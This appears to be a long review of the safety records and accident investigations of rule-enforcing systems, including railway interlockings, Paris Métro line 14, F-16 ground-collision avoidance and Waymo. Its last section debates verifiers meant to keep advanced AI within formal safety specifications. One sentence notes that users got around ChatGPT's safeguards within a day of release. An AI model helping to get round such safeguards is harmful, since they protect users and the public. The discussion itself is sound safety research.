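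Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss a more casual use of the same technology, in which an engineer at Anthropic had Claude describe one of the company's software packages in Lean. The exercise led to 16 sets of corrections. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, accept that the bugs were real but deny that such an exercise shows that the code is correct. A checked proof about a model's description of a program covers only that description. They expect the difficult work to move from writing proofs to choosing the specification and the assumptions.

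Keles is optimistic about machine-written proofs but wants people to stop using the phrase "formally verified software". He argues that people can examine and confirm a bug report, whereas a proof depends on definitions and models that few people read. When proofs were rare, reviewers studied those definitions, and researchers staked their reputations on them. He estimates that AI may have multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by a thousand, far more than reviewers can study in the same way. He proposes that people state which properties of which program they have verified, along with all of the proof's assumptions. For the October project, the claim would be the absence of crashes at 239 entry points, in single-threaded RISC-V programs, provided that Rocq and the models of the processor and Linux are correct.

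## The safety record of systems in service

Railways, an air force and a driverless taxi company have all used automatic safety systems long enough to have a record. An accident count means little without the hours or miles of operation and a comparison with how an alternative would have done the same job, and that comparison is usually missing.

### What an interlocking enforces

An interlocking is the equipment that keeps a railway signal at red until the route beyond it is safe. *A History of Formal Methods in Railways* (ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. When a signaller requests a route, the interlocking reserves the track for one train and locks the points, the movable rails that steer trains from one track to another. The signal can clear only after both steps. Once the train has passed, the interlocking releases the track for others. The first interlockings,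 in 1843, were mechanical, and computers began to take over the job in 1978.

The interlocking rules are meant to prevent two trains from occupying the same place and points from moving under a train. *Industrial-Strength Verification of Solid State Interlocking Programs* (Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) expresses the rule about points as an invariant: whenever the interlocking commands points to move, detectors have confirmed that every section of track over them is empty.

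An interlocking would have prevented the collision on the shuttle line. At minute 15, C's signal would have stayed red because B was still on the single track, regardless of B's timetabled running time. The interlocking replaces an assumption about B's speed with a measurement of its position. It relies on other assumptions, such as that the detectors register every train and that trains stop at red signals.

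Iliasov and colleagues consider it "almost hopeless" to prove that trains can't collide, because drivers sometimes misjudge their braking and railways deliberately let trains couple together or share a platform. Engineers instead prove that an interlocking follows established signalling principles, such as keeping a stretch of track free beyond a red signal in case a train stops late. The argument that these principles are sufficient is based on expert review, risk assessment and two centuries of running trains, so the proof relies on a service record.

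### Paris Métro line 14

Line 14 opened in October 1998 as the first driverless line of the Paris Métro. Boulanger's *Validation and Verification of METEOR safety software* reports that it had seven stations, platform doors, and 19 trains that could run 85 seconds apart. The safety-critical software locates the trains, limits their speed and brakes them. Its developers used the B method, in which engineers refine a mathematical specification in steps until it is a program, and prove that each step preserves the specified properties.

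ter Beek and colleagues report that the model had about 115,000 lines and required 27,800 separate proofs. A computer found more than 90% of them automatically, and people had to guide the rest. The developers didn't run unit tests, which try out small pieces of a program one at a time, on the safety-critical parts. They tested only how the parts worked together and how the whole system behaved.

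*25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2016) reports that the software had never needed a modification since the line opened. Bonvoisin was in charge of railway reliability and safety at RATP, the public company that runs the Métro. CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* claims more than 25 years of reliability, but CLEARSY sells the tool that engineers used for the proofs. Neither statement is a count of incidents, and the software could have made errors that didn't lead to a modification.

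Even a perfect record would not show that the software is as safe as its designers intended. If all 19 trains had run for 20 hours a day during the 18 years to 2016, they would have accumulated about 2.5 million hours. By the $3/n$ rule, if no dangerous failures had occurred in that time, we could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below about one in 830,000 hours. The usual requirement for an airliner's critical systems is 1,200 times stricter. Only the proofs and the other checks on the software could justify believing that line 14 comes near that level.

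As part of those other checks, RATP validated the software separately from the supplier. *Validation and verification of METEOR safety software* (Boulanger and Gallardo, 2000) describes more than 5,000 tests on a simulator. The work led to 400 safety criticisms of the specifications and revealed 110 anomalies in the safety-critical software. The developers corrected all the safety-critical anomalies before releasing the final version.

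This is hard to reconcile with the line's reputation for software in which nobody found a bug after the proof was complete. Both could be true, since the 110 anomalies come from three versions of the software for three kinds of equipment, and the proofs for some of those versions may not have been finished. But RATP clearly relied on tests as well as proofs, so the record should be credited to both.

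Boulanger and Gallardo also checked the data that describe the track and the trains. The supplier's tools converted the data into a form the software could use. RATP converted them back and compared the result with the original, which exposed "a great many errors" that a proof of the software would not have revealed.

### Proof and testing on the same software

RATP's experience also offers something close to a controlled comparison of testing and proof. An earlier system, SACEM, has supervised trains on line A of the Paris suburban railway since 1989. It had already passed its planned tests when trials on the track revealed unsafe behaviour. Software experts then did proofs by hand and found safety bugs that the tests had missed. Bonvoisin reports no unsafe behaviour in the 26 years that followed.

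From 2010, RATP applied its own proof method to software that suppliers had already written and validated, including controllers for lines 5 and 13. According to Bonvoisin, the method revealed unsafe bugs every time, and engineers could fix them before the software went into service. RATP and the suppliers checked the same programs, so differences between tunnels or suppliers can't explain why RATP found bugs that the suppliers had missed. RATP also found that replacing validation tests with proof cut total validation work by about 25%.

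The comparison favours proof in one respect, because the tests came first and had already removed the bugs they could find. Nobody knows how many of those bugs the proofs would have missed. On line 14, where the developers used proof from the start, RATP's tests found many anomalies. An operator that can afford both methods has good reason to use both. The number of bugs found also doesn't show how many accidents were avoided, since some bugs might never have caused one.

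### SafeCap and British signalling data

Computer-based interlockings of the same type share a core program, but each station needs its own data describing its routes, signals and points. *Verification of railway interlocking systems* (2015) explains that Belgian engineers prepared these data by hand, and that the expert who wrote them also ran the tests. A second engineer reviewed the data, but if the expert misunderstood something, the mistake could affect both the data and the tests.

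SafeCap, a tool that grew out of research at Newcastle University, checks such data for British main lines. By their 2022 paper, Iliasov and colleagues had turned 55 signalling principles into invariants. SafeCap tries to prove separately that each possible change in the interlocking's state preserves each invariant. With 10,000 possible changes, this means 550,000 small proofs. Checking every state directly would be infeasible, because there can be around $2^{2000}$. One large project required about 6.2 million proofs, and SafeCap finished in less than five minutes.

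In two years, the team checked 26 interlockings. Six of the checks were trials on data with known errors, some of them planted. SafeCap consistently found these errors within minutes, whereas manual checks would have taken weeks. The other 20 checks were part of live signalling projects.

Signalling engineers still have to interpret the violations SafeCap reports, because not all of them are mistakes. Some are deliberate exceptions, for instance to let a train shunt back and forth in a siding. Some are false alarms, because SafeCap can't prove every true statement. Others are harmless for now only because of a rule elsewhere in the data, which a later engineer might change without realising what depends on it.

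The trials show that SafeCap can find known errors, but not how many unknown ones it misses. At the time of the paper, the tool was only advisory and engineers still carried out all the usual checks and tests, so if none of the 20 live interlockings ever causes an accident, nobody will be able to tell how much SafeCap contributed.

*Configurable Interlocking Verification* (Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) reports that SafeCap has since been used in a "substantial number" of live projects, but gives no new total. The paper also states that SafeCap covers only some of the checks on an interlocking's data, which are only some of the checks on a signalling system. It can't detect, for example, a signal wired to the wrong output.

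Similar tools check the data for metros. In a first test of one at Siemens, engineers deliberately corrupted the data and expected the tool to find three errors. According to ter Beek and colleagues, it found four, and the extra one was a real defect that people had missed.

### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

Auto GCAS, the system that automatically pulls fighter aircraft up before they hit the ground, is a backup controller to the pilot. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, the system uses GPS and a digital terrain map to compare the aircraft's expected path with the ground ahead. If a crash is imminent, it takes over at the last instant.

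The US Air Force's Air Combat Command, which is responsible for combat aircraft, ranks the system's goals as first doing no harm, second not interfering with the pilot, and third preventing collisions. An earlier pull-up would leave more room for error, but it would also interrupt low flying that the pilot had under control. Pilots might then stop trusting the system or switch it off.

DefenceTalk reports that before Auto GCAS, US Air Force F-16s had 34 such crashes between 1992 and 2004, which killed 24 people. That is about 2.6 crashes a year. The system entered service on the F-16 in 2014, and more than 600 aircraft had it by 2016, according to Asia Times. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits it with 12 saves and 13 surviving pilots, since one aircraft had two people aboard. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* puts the figures at 11 aircraft and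 12 pilots.

These saves are more informative than a year without crashes, because in each case an aircraft was heading for the ground and the system pulled it up. Counting each one as a save still required someone to judge that the pilot wouldn't have recovered in time. A list of saves leaves out the failures. Measuring how much safer the F-16 has become would require data on the crashes of equipped aircraft and the hours they flew.

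According to the laboratory's page, Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of the deaths in these crashes, which account for 75% of all F-16 deaths. If both figures are right, the system could prevent just under three-quarters of all F-16 deaths. But the 98% describes what the system can do, and a dozen saves are too few to confirm such a precise figure. Edwards Air Force Base reports more than 2,000 automatic recoveries in flight tests from 2010, which are better evidence that the manoeuvre works, at least under test conditions.

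Auto GCAS also needs electrical power and navigation data. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes an F-16 that crashed in South Korea after a partial electrical failure that began 11 seconds after take-off. Within half a minute, the aircraft started to lose essential systems, including navigation and Auto GCAS.

Two other crashes suggest how a single fault can affect both the pilot and the backup. Seventh Air Force's *Navigation system failure, severe weather, spatial disorientation lead to F-16C crash* describes a December 2023 accident in South Korea, in which a combined GPS and inertial navigation unit failed in bad weather and the pilot lost the main flight instruments. The Accident Investigation Board (2021) blamed a fatal crash in Michigan in December 2020 on the pilot's disorientation at night and listed degraded GPS tracking as a contributing factor.

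These findings don't show that Auto GCAS malfunctioned, or even that both aircraft had it. But a pilot who loses the instruments in cloud is especially likely to need an automatic recovery, and a system that relies on GPS may not be able to provide it. Engineers who multiply two failure rates to estimate the benefit of a backup would miss this, because the failures aren't independent.

### Waymo's crash rates

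Waymo's driverless taxis can be compared with a large group of people who drive in the same cities, whereas the railway and F-16 records have no such comparison group. The cars use neural networks to interpret sensor data and predict what other road users will do, alongside conventional software. The crash figures cover the whole car, however, so they can't show how much of its safety comes from learned components and how much from programmed rules or maps.

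*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the main comparisons. The first two rows come from Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, who used crash reports. The other rows are based on insurance claims by people who held a driver or company responsible for damage or injury.

| Outcome | Waymo miles (million) | Compared with | Reduction (%) |
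|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes reported to police | 7.1 | human drivers | 55 |
| Crashes with any reported injury | 7.1 | human drivers | 80 |
| Claims for property damage | 25.3 | all human-driven cars | 88 |
| Claims for injury | 25.3 | all human-driven cars | 92 |
| Claims for property damage | 25.3 | newer human-driven cars | 86 |
| Claims for injury | 25.3 | newer human-driven cars | 90 |

Waymo's cars are newer than most, but the last two rows show that this accounts for only a small part of the difference. Newer cars often brake automatically in an emergency, and the figures imply that their drivers had roughly 14% fewer property claims and 20% fewer injury claims than average.

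Kusano and colleagues later extended their study to 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash, and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at junctions. Waymo has since reported an overall reduction in injury crashes of 82%, close to the 80% in the first study. The results have therefore stayed fairly stable as the fleet has grown. However, an average can hide a rule that the cars repeatedly break, as Waymo's recall over stopped school buses illustrates.

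Most objections to the comparison concern the data on human drivers. People often don't report minor crashes to the police, whereas driverless-car companies have to report theirs to the federal government. Kusano and colleagues corrected for this and for differences in vehicles and roads, but the size of the correction affects the result. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) acknowledges that crash databases record severity in different ways and contain few of the most severe crashes. Insurance claims don't depend on police reports, but they largely leave out crashes for which nobody blamed the driverless car.

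*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types without using mileage. Suppose 40 of 100 human crashes happen at junctions. If a driverless fleet has 90% fewer crashes at junctions and 50% fewer elsewhere, it has 4 junction crashes and 30 others, so the share at junctions falls from 40% to about 12%. Kusano's results therefore suggest that the share should be lower, and *Where ADS Crashes Differ* notes that the two approaches agree. But a fleet with 40 junction crashes and 300 others would have the same share, so the mix can't show that driverless cars crash less.

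Waymo's record is also weak evidence about the safety of other learned systems. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared Waymo with Cruise in San Francisco. In their driverless pilot operations, Waymo had 14.1 crashes per million miles and Cruise had 58.6, a difference that only a count of crashes could reveal. These rates come from only about 14 crashes in one million miles for Waymo and 29 in half a million for Cruise, but the 95% confidence intervals (about 8 to 24 and 39 to 83) do not overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

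### What certification standards accept

Developers usually need a regulator's or assessor's approval before a system can enter service. The main software standard for European railways has been EN 50128, which EN 50716 is now replacing. Bonvoisin explains that EN 50128 highly recommends formal methods for the two highest safety levels but still allows developers to rely entirely on tests. Because European law requires fair competition for public contracts, RATP couldn't insist on the B method, so it asked for B or a method equally capable of proving safety. Some suppliers chose methods without proofs, and RATP gave two of them tools for proving their software afterwards.

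On Line 14, proof replaced unit tests but not tests of the complete system. Iliasov and colleagues considered it a minor change to use SafeCap in an advisory role when checking interlocking data, because the usual checks could still catch an error it missed. If SafeCap replaced those checks, a missed error could reach the track, so the team was preparing a full safety case under European risk-assessment rules.

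Similarly, the aircraft software standard, DO-178C, has a supplement on formal methods, DO-333, that allows proofs to replace some tests. Developers must still test the software on the computer that will run it, because a proof about source code doesn't cover faults in the hardware or the compiled program.

These standards depend on tracing each piece of code to a written requirement, which developers can't do for the individual weights of a neural network. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency therefore proposed a different approach in a concept paper on machine learning, whose second issue appeared in 2024. The agency asks developers to define the conditions in which the model will operate, show that the training and test data represent those conditions, and provide evidence that the model performs well on unseen data. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work with them,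 not ones that replace them. Its main requirements address unrepresentative data and distribution shift, which are the weak points of any statistical guarantee.

### The missing comparison

Nobody has compared the accident records of two similar metro lines, one with formally proved software and one with software that was only tested. Line 14 also has platform doors, which keep people off the track, and an operator that repeated much of the supplier's validation, so it might have had the same record with well-tested software and no proofs. Comparing it with Waymo would be even less useful, because a metro train doesn't have to avoid cyclists or choose where to turn.

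A trial based on accidents would probably fail anyway, because serious failures of train-control software are so rare that two lines could run for decades without one, whichever method their developers had used. Waymo's cars crash often enough for statisticians to measure a difference, which is one reason the best statistics on systems in service are for one that relies heavily on learned models.

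Researchers could learn more by counting dangerous bugs instead of accidents. RATP has bought software for lines it operates in the same city, both from suppliers that used the B method and from others that didn't. If it published the size of each program and the number of dangerous bugs engineers found in it after the supplier had declared it finished, researchers could estimate how much proof reduces such bugs. The suppliers might still differ in skill, but researchers wouldn't have to wait for an accident to make the comparison.

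## What accident and incident investigations found

Accident investigations can show step by step how a system that enforces rules came to endanger people. Their reports give no failure rates, because investigators study failures, not the hours of operation without one. Accidents that a constraint prevented don't produce reports either. The seven cases therefore show what kinds of failure constraint-based systems don't prevent, but they can't supply the missing comparison with the safety of learned systems.

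The table sorts the cases by which of the three links between a decision and safety failed. It includes Waymo's system, which relies heavily on learned models, for comparison.

| What failed | Cases |
|---|---|
| A decision broke a written rule | Cambrian Coast line, 2017; Tsuen Wan line, 2019; Waymo and school buses, 2025 |
| The model didn't match the world | Airbus A320 at Warsaw, 1993 |
| The rules were too weak and the model was wrong | Blackout in Spain and Portugal, 2025 |
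| None of these, but the service stopped | British flight plans, 2023; IndiGo, 2025 |

### Speed limits lost in a restart

The Cambrian lines in Wales have no signals beside the track. A computer at Machynlleth, called the radio block centre, sends each train permission to proceed and a maximum speed, and equipment on the train enforces that speed. On 20 October 2017, a train passed through a 30 km/h restriction near Barmouth at about 80 km/h, because the radio block centre hadn't sent it the restriction.

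*Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, found that all seven temporary speed restrictions on the line were missing and that all seven protected level crossings. One restriction gave people at a crossing enough time to cross after seeing a train. If they could see 200 metres along the track, they would have 24 seconds with a train travelling at 30 km/h, but only 9 seconds at 80 km/h. Nobody was hurt.

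Just after 23:00 the evening before, a train requested a section of track that it had already released and that was now part of another train's route. The radio block centre restarted, which was its programmed safe response to such conflicts. These restarts happened 10 to 12 times a year. The centre kept permanent speed limits in memory that survives a restart, but not temporary ones, so a separate server had to send those again. The part of the server's program that did this had stopped, probably because of a corrupted database. Investigators couldn't confirm the cause because staff had deleted the database and overwritten logs while restoring the service.

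Before trains could run again, signallers had to compare the restrictions on their screen with a printed list. The screen should have shown what the radio block centre had in its memory. But the part of the program that had stopped also supplied the screen's data, so the screen went on showing the restrictions from before the restart, with green flags marking them as active. These matched the printed list, and the signallers let the trains run. Three trains passed over the line the next morning before the driver of the fourth reported a fault.

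The technical rules for the line set a target of at most one dangerous failure in a billion hours. The server's designers had aimed for a lower level of reliability and relied on the signallers' check to make up the difference. This could work only if the upload and the check couldn't fail together, but no written requirement called for separate data paths. RAIB thinks the engineers who wrote the program probably didn't know separate paths were necessary. By October 2017, the system had been in full operation for about 58,000 hours. If it had met the target, its chance of a dangerous failure in that time would have been less than 0.01%, so even one failure is strong evidence that it missed the target.

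An independent assessor, Lloyd's Register Rail, came close to exposing the problem. The manufacturer, Ansaldo STS, had based its safety argument on a version of the server that was still in development for a French high-speed line. The assessor asked for evidence of an independent assessment of that version, and classed the request in its most serious category. It closed the request after seeing a review by the French railway. The French project later moved its temporary restrictions into memory that survives a restart, so that track workers would not have to check them. Ansaldo STS considered the same change unnecessary in Wales because the signallers checked the screen.

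The new design has also been in use on the Welsh line since May 2022, according to *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (Stewart, 2024), a letter from Britain's rail regulator. Network Rail, which runs the track, tested the design, but Stewart notes that conventional testing can't completely guarantee software and that the main evidence is compliance with software development standards. Earlier versions of those standards also applied to the faulty design. A better reason for confidence is that the restrictions no longer depend on a fresh upload after every restart.

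The radio block centre sent permissions that complied with every limit in its memory but violated one that was missing from it. Signallers had entered that limit, and it was still on their printed list. A proof covering only the radio block centre could therefore have been correct and still not have protected anyone at the crossing.

### A crossover missing from the backup computer

The signalling system on Hong Kong's Tsuen Wan metro line lost a constraint when a backup computer took over. At 2:44 a.m. on 18 March 2019, the metro company MTR was rehearsing a breakdown of the new system with 34 trains and no passengers aboard. A train entering Central station at 19 km/h hit another leaving at 31 km/h on a crossover, a track that connects two lines. One driver pressed the emergency stop button too late to prevent the collision. Both drivers went to hospital and left the same day.

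The system should have allowed only one train at a time onto the crossover. The Hong Kong government's engineering department (EMSD) published *Investigation Report on Incident of the New Signalling System Testing* (2019), which explains why it didn't. Three computers could control that part of the line. The main computer and the first backup always held the same data, so bad data that stopped one might stop the other. To avoid this, the designers kept the third computer partly separate. The main computer sent it updates ten times a second but left out six kinds of data, including the record of "conflict zones", places such as crossovers where two trains could collide.

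When the third computer took over, it was supposed to rebuild that record from its stored map and from trackside equipment, but a programming error from July 2017 prevented this. In the rehearsal, staff simulated a failure of the first two computers. The third took control without any record of the crossover at Central and allowed both trains to enter.

The design documents listed some of the data that the third computer wouldn't receive but didn't mention conflict zones, so the people who checked the software had no written requirement to test. The contractor also hadn't fully simulated conflicting routes with the third computer in charge. After the accident, investigators ran the same software on simulators in Hong Kong and Toronto and reproduced the collision. Roderick Smith, one of the experts EMSD consulted, pointed out that complex software is difficult and perhaps impossible to test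 for everything that might happen, but the third computer was there to handle exactly this situation, a takeover with trains approaching a crossover.

An independent safety assessor had raised doubts in October 2018. In February and March 2019, the assessor told MTR that it didn't believe the system fully met international standards, and that the likelihood of an unsafe incident was unacceptably high. MTR postponed the opening of the new system by six months but continued the rehearsals. It had hired the assessor to judge whether the system was ready for passengers, not for tests with trains, and no one clearly told MTR to stop testing. The warnings concerned the software's general quality, and EMSD's consultants thought that even a planned audit of the code might have missed this error.

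Another of the experts, Felix Schmid, found that MTR had specifically requested the third computer to help it meet a strict target for keeping trains running. The computer was meant to prevent delays, but it also introduced a new way for trains to collide.

MTR suspended all tests of the new system on three lines. EMSD required MTR to complete the repairs and pass an inspection before resuming tests with moving trains on the Tsuen Wan line. MTR also promised to have the assessor approve such tests in future, to simulate more situations, and to reconsider the backup arrangement with its contractor.

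In both railway cases, a constraint disappeared while a computer was restarting or handing over control. An invariant has to hold during restarts and handovers too, but a proof about normal operation can easily leave them out. Engineers can guard against such losses by having a separate program compare the constraints in use with the original list before any train moves. On the Cambrian line, signalling staff later began to check the restrictions against a separate data log after every restart, and maintenance staff checked daily that the system was sending the restrictions to trains.

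### Waymo and stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights to let children on or off. In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in just over 3,000 driverless cars because the cars could drive past such buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, had reported 19 violations that autumn, at least five of them after Waymo had updated the software to prevent such violations.

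None of the 19 violations injured anyone, so the problem couldn't show up in Waymo's low crash rates. The district noticed it because its buses carry cameras that record cars passing them. Counting violations of a particular rule can therefore expose a danger before anyone is hurt, but only if someone chooses the rule and keeps count.

The rule is easy to write down, and a safety filter could hold the car still while the bus's lights were flashing. But the filter would work only if the car recognised the bus and its lights, and nobody can specify how to do that with a formula. Waymo updated its cars within weeks, while the Cambrian line waited more than four years for a permanent repair and relied on extra checks by staff in the meantime. However, an update to a learned system is only an attempt to make violations rarer, and Waymo's first update wasn't enough, since five more violations followed.

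### Nine seconds at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people aboard ran off the end of a wet runway at Warsaw and hit an embankment, with its landing software working as its designers intended. One of the pilots and a passenger died.

Besides wheel brakes, the A320 uses ground spoilers and thrust reversers to slow down after landing. The spoilers are panels on the wings that rise to destroy lift and press the wheels onto the runway, and the reversers turn part of the engines' thrust forwards. Both are dangerous in the air. In 1991, a reverser opened on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 in flight, and all 223 people aboard died. To prevent deployment in the air, the A320's computers released the reversers only when the shock absorbers on both main landing gear legs were compressed, which took a load of at least 6.3 tonnes on each. They released the spoilers under the same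 condition, or if the wheels on both legs were turning faster than 72 knots. The pilots could not override these conditions.

Other crews had reported sudden changes of wind, so the pilots approached 20 knots faster than normal, as their airline's manual allowed. They also banked to the right to counter a crosswind. The right wheels touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, but at that speed the wings were still carrying much of the aircraft's weight. The left leg met the condition nine seconds and 755 metres later. The spoilers and reversers then began to work, and the wheel brakes followed after about four seconds. The tyres were sliding on a layer of water, and the aircraft left the runway at 72 knots (about 133 km/h).

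Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) calculated that the aircraft needed about 310 metres more to stop. Its figures also allow a rough estimate of how much the nine seconds mattered. When the left leg touched down, the aircraft was moving at 154 knots with 1,275 metres of runway left, so it needed about 1,585 metres in all. At the first contact it was moving at 170 knots. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so with the same average braking from that moment it would have needed

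$$1585 \times \left(\frac{170}{154}\right)^2 \approx 1930 \text{ metres}.$$

The aircraft had 2,030 metres of runway left and, on this estimate, would have stopped about 100 metres before the end. That margin is too small to rely on when the runway is flooded, but the delay may well be why the aircraft overran.

The commission nevertheless attributed the accident to the crew's decisions and found that the aircraft's design had affected their actions. By the time of the landing, the wind had shifted to a tailwind of about 18 knots, above the limit of 10. The control tower's wind report was out of date, but the cockpit display showed the change. The pilots could still have climbed away and tried again. A slower landing would also have put more weight on the wheels, releasing the spoilers and reversers sooner.

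The condition was flawed even if the crew was to blame. Its designers wanted the spoilers and reversers to be available on the ground and never in the air. They assumed that an aircraft on the ground soon presses firmly on both landing gear legs, which was false in a fast landing on one side. The handbrake that released on a hot day depended on the same kind of assumption. Even if engineers had proved that the software followed its conditions, the aircraft would still have rolled for nine seconds without its spoilers or reversers.

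The commission recommended that Airbus study an emergency override and that Lufthansa's manual include how much more runway a faster landing needs. An override would have helped at Warsaw, but it would also let a pilot open a reverser in flight by mistake. Reducing the required load would let the computers detect a landing sooner, but it would also make them more likely to register a brief bounce as a landing. The software treats 6.3 tonnes as a hard constraint, but the person who chose that number was balancing the risk of late detection against the risk of false detection.

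### A power schedule without enough voltage control

Electricity schedules also depend on machines behaving as planners expect. A schedule has to match supply to demand, but the grid needs power stations to keep the voltage within limits too. They do this partly by absorbing reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Absorbing more of it lowers the voltage.

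According to the Spanish government's report of June 2025, the grid operator had scheduled ten conventional power stations for voltage control on 28 April. One became unavailable the evening before, and the operator didn't replace it. This left fewer of these stations running than on any earlier day in 2025. Several of them absorbed less reactive power than the rules required. As the voltage rose, generators disconnected to prevent damage, which raised the voltage further. Within seconds, almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power.

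There was enough generation to meet demand, so the schedule would have passed a check of that constraint. It failed partly because some power stations didn't behave as planned. The rules were also too weak, since they let most solar and wind farms run without adjusting to changes in voltage. After the blackout, the operator scheduled more conventional stations, which costs more, and Spain's regulator changed the rules so that renewable plants could help control voltage.

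### One flight plan that stopped the rest

Sometimes a system protects people by not giving an answer, but the lack of an answer also causes harm. On 28 August 2023, NATS, the company that runs Britain's air traffic control, lost its automatic processing of flight plans. The cause was a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris that passed two navigation points with the same three-letter code, one in North Dakota and the other in Normandy. The software confused them and couldn't work out a valid route through British airspace, so it stopped to avoid giving controllers wrong information. The backup then received the same plan and stopped too. Both systems stopped within about 20 seconds.

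NATS had a few hours of flight plans stored. After that, staff had to enter plans by hand, which was much slower, so NATS restricted the number of flights. Controllers could track the aircraft in the air throughout, but the disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers.

The software had handled about 15 million plans in the previous five years without this failure. That record would have supported a very low estimate of the failure rate per plan, but the consequences of one failure extended far beyond one plan. Rejecting that plan, alerting a person and continuing with the rest would have been just as safe. NATS has since changed the software so that the same combination of codes doesn't stop it.

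The British backup failed because it ran the same software on the same data as the main system. Hong Kong's designers tried to avoid this by withholding some data from their third computer, but an error then kept that computer from rebuilding the data it needed. Separating a backup from the main system makes it less likely that both stop together, but it also means checking that the backup still holds every safety constraint.

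### IndiGo's rosters and the rules on rest

In December 2025, IndiGo, India's largest airline, did not have enough pilots to fly its timetable under new fatigue rules. The rules raised pilots' weekly rest from 36 to 48 hours and cut the night landings allowed per pilot from six a week to two. The last of these rules took effect on 1 November. IndiGo cancelled more than 1,000 flights on 5 December alone.

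That day, India's aviation regulator exempted IndiGo's A320 pilots from the new limits on night flying until 10 February 2026. It also let all airlines count leave towards weekly rest again. A few days later, the government ordered IndiGo to cut its timetable by 10%.

A solver could have shown that no roster covered all of IndiGo's flights with the available pilots under the new rules. That wouldn't have proved the rules were at fault, because the result depended just as much on the number of flights and the number of pilots, and IndiGo controlled both. Other Indian airlines kept flying under the same rules. The regulator later fined IndiGo and criticised it for planning too tightly and preparing poorly for the change. It would have been better for the airline to sell fewer tickets for December than for the regulator to relax the limits after passengers were stranded.

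The added risk from the exemption is also hard to estimate. If the shuttle operator shortens a 12-minute gap to 11, we can calculate that half of the spare time is gone, but we have no similar way to calculate how much more dangerous a tired pilot's third night landing is than the second. Experience wouldn't settle the question either. IndiGo flies roughly 2,000 flights a day, or about 134,000 during the exemption. By the $3/n$ rule, that many flights without a fatal crash would show only that the rate was below about one in 45,000 flights, while airlines worldwide have roughly one fatal accident in several million. The exemption could therefore have multiplied the risk many times without causing a crash to investigate.

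## Whether the constraints can be written down completely

Two trains collided in Hong Kong before engineers learned that a backup computer had lost a constraint. Researchers disagree about how far anyone can find such gaps beforehand. Much of the disagreement concerns a proposal to put advanced AI systems under mathematical guarantees.

### Safe without being exact

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to supply a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, and the safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier provides a proof that the system satisfies the specification in that model, or at least an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. Dalrymple and colleagues consider testing alone too weak for dangerous systems. For example, testers examined ChatGPT for months,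 but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

They acknowledge that the specification is difficult to write. A rule against actions that might harm a person needs formal definitions of harm and of causing it, and neither is easy to define in general. They suggest defining harm separately for each use, or combining several specifications. They would also like the public to help decide how much risk is acceptable, since a proof can't settle that.

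The world model doesn't have to be exact, for the same reason that reachability analysis can use a set larger than the true one. Let $W$ be everything that could really happen after a decision, $M$ everything that the model allows to happen, and $H$ all the harmful outcomes. Then

$$W \subseteq M \ \text{ and }\ M \cap H = \emptyset \quad\Rightarrow\quad W \cap H = \emptyset .$$

If the model leaves out nothing that can really happen, and nothing it allows is harmful, then nothing harmful can happen.

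If the shuttle operator had assumed only that a crossing takes at most 15 minutes, and kept the usual 2 minutes to spare, C would have started at minute 20. B would have left the track by then, at minute 16, and nobody would have needed to know about its speed limit. But C's passengers would have to wait five minutes longer, even on days when every crossing takes 10 minutes.

But B could also break down halfway, so no limit on the crossing time is certain to hold. The operator can drop the limit and rely on a track detector, as an interlocking does.

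### The critics and the reply

Andrew Dickson argues that engineers can't model the physical world well enough for strong proofs about it. His main example is the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to rule out certain bugs, but the tool couldn't rule out a defective transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for only a fifth of the risk, so even perfect software would leave most of the risk in place.

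Living things are even harder to model. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating a human body, with its 36 trillion cells, over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. He also doubts that anyone could measure a real body in enough detail to start such a simulation.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing software, likes formal verification but argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that large AI models are far too big for it. He says developers who instead prove safety relative to a world model still face the difficulty and have "just moved it around a bit", because they must show that the model matches the world. He would rather they spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

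Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, has replied to both. She agrees that no model is exact but argues that a model only has to be conservative. For example, a virus must enter a cell to infect it, so a program could compare the virus's proteins with those on the surface of human cells and reject any virus that might get in. The program would also reject some useful gene therapies.

This is a good answer to the claim that only a simulation of the whole body would be enough, but it doesn't cover every danger. Dickson mentions that a DNA sequence could also do harm if somebody inserted it directly into human cells. Even the narrower check needs a reliable model of how proteins bind to each other.

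Ammann also recommends the approach only for things that science understands well, such as power grids and supply chains. She excludes chatbots because nobody can formally specify a safe conversation. This removes some of Dickson's hardest cases, such as misinformation, from the dispute but leaves them without a guarantee. Ammann largely agrees with Hatfield-Dodds about the size of AI models. The verifier would check what the AI proposes to do, as a safety filter does, and wouldn't need to analyse the AI itself.

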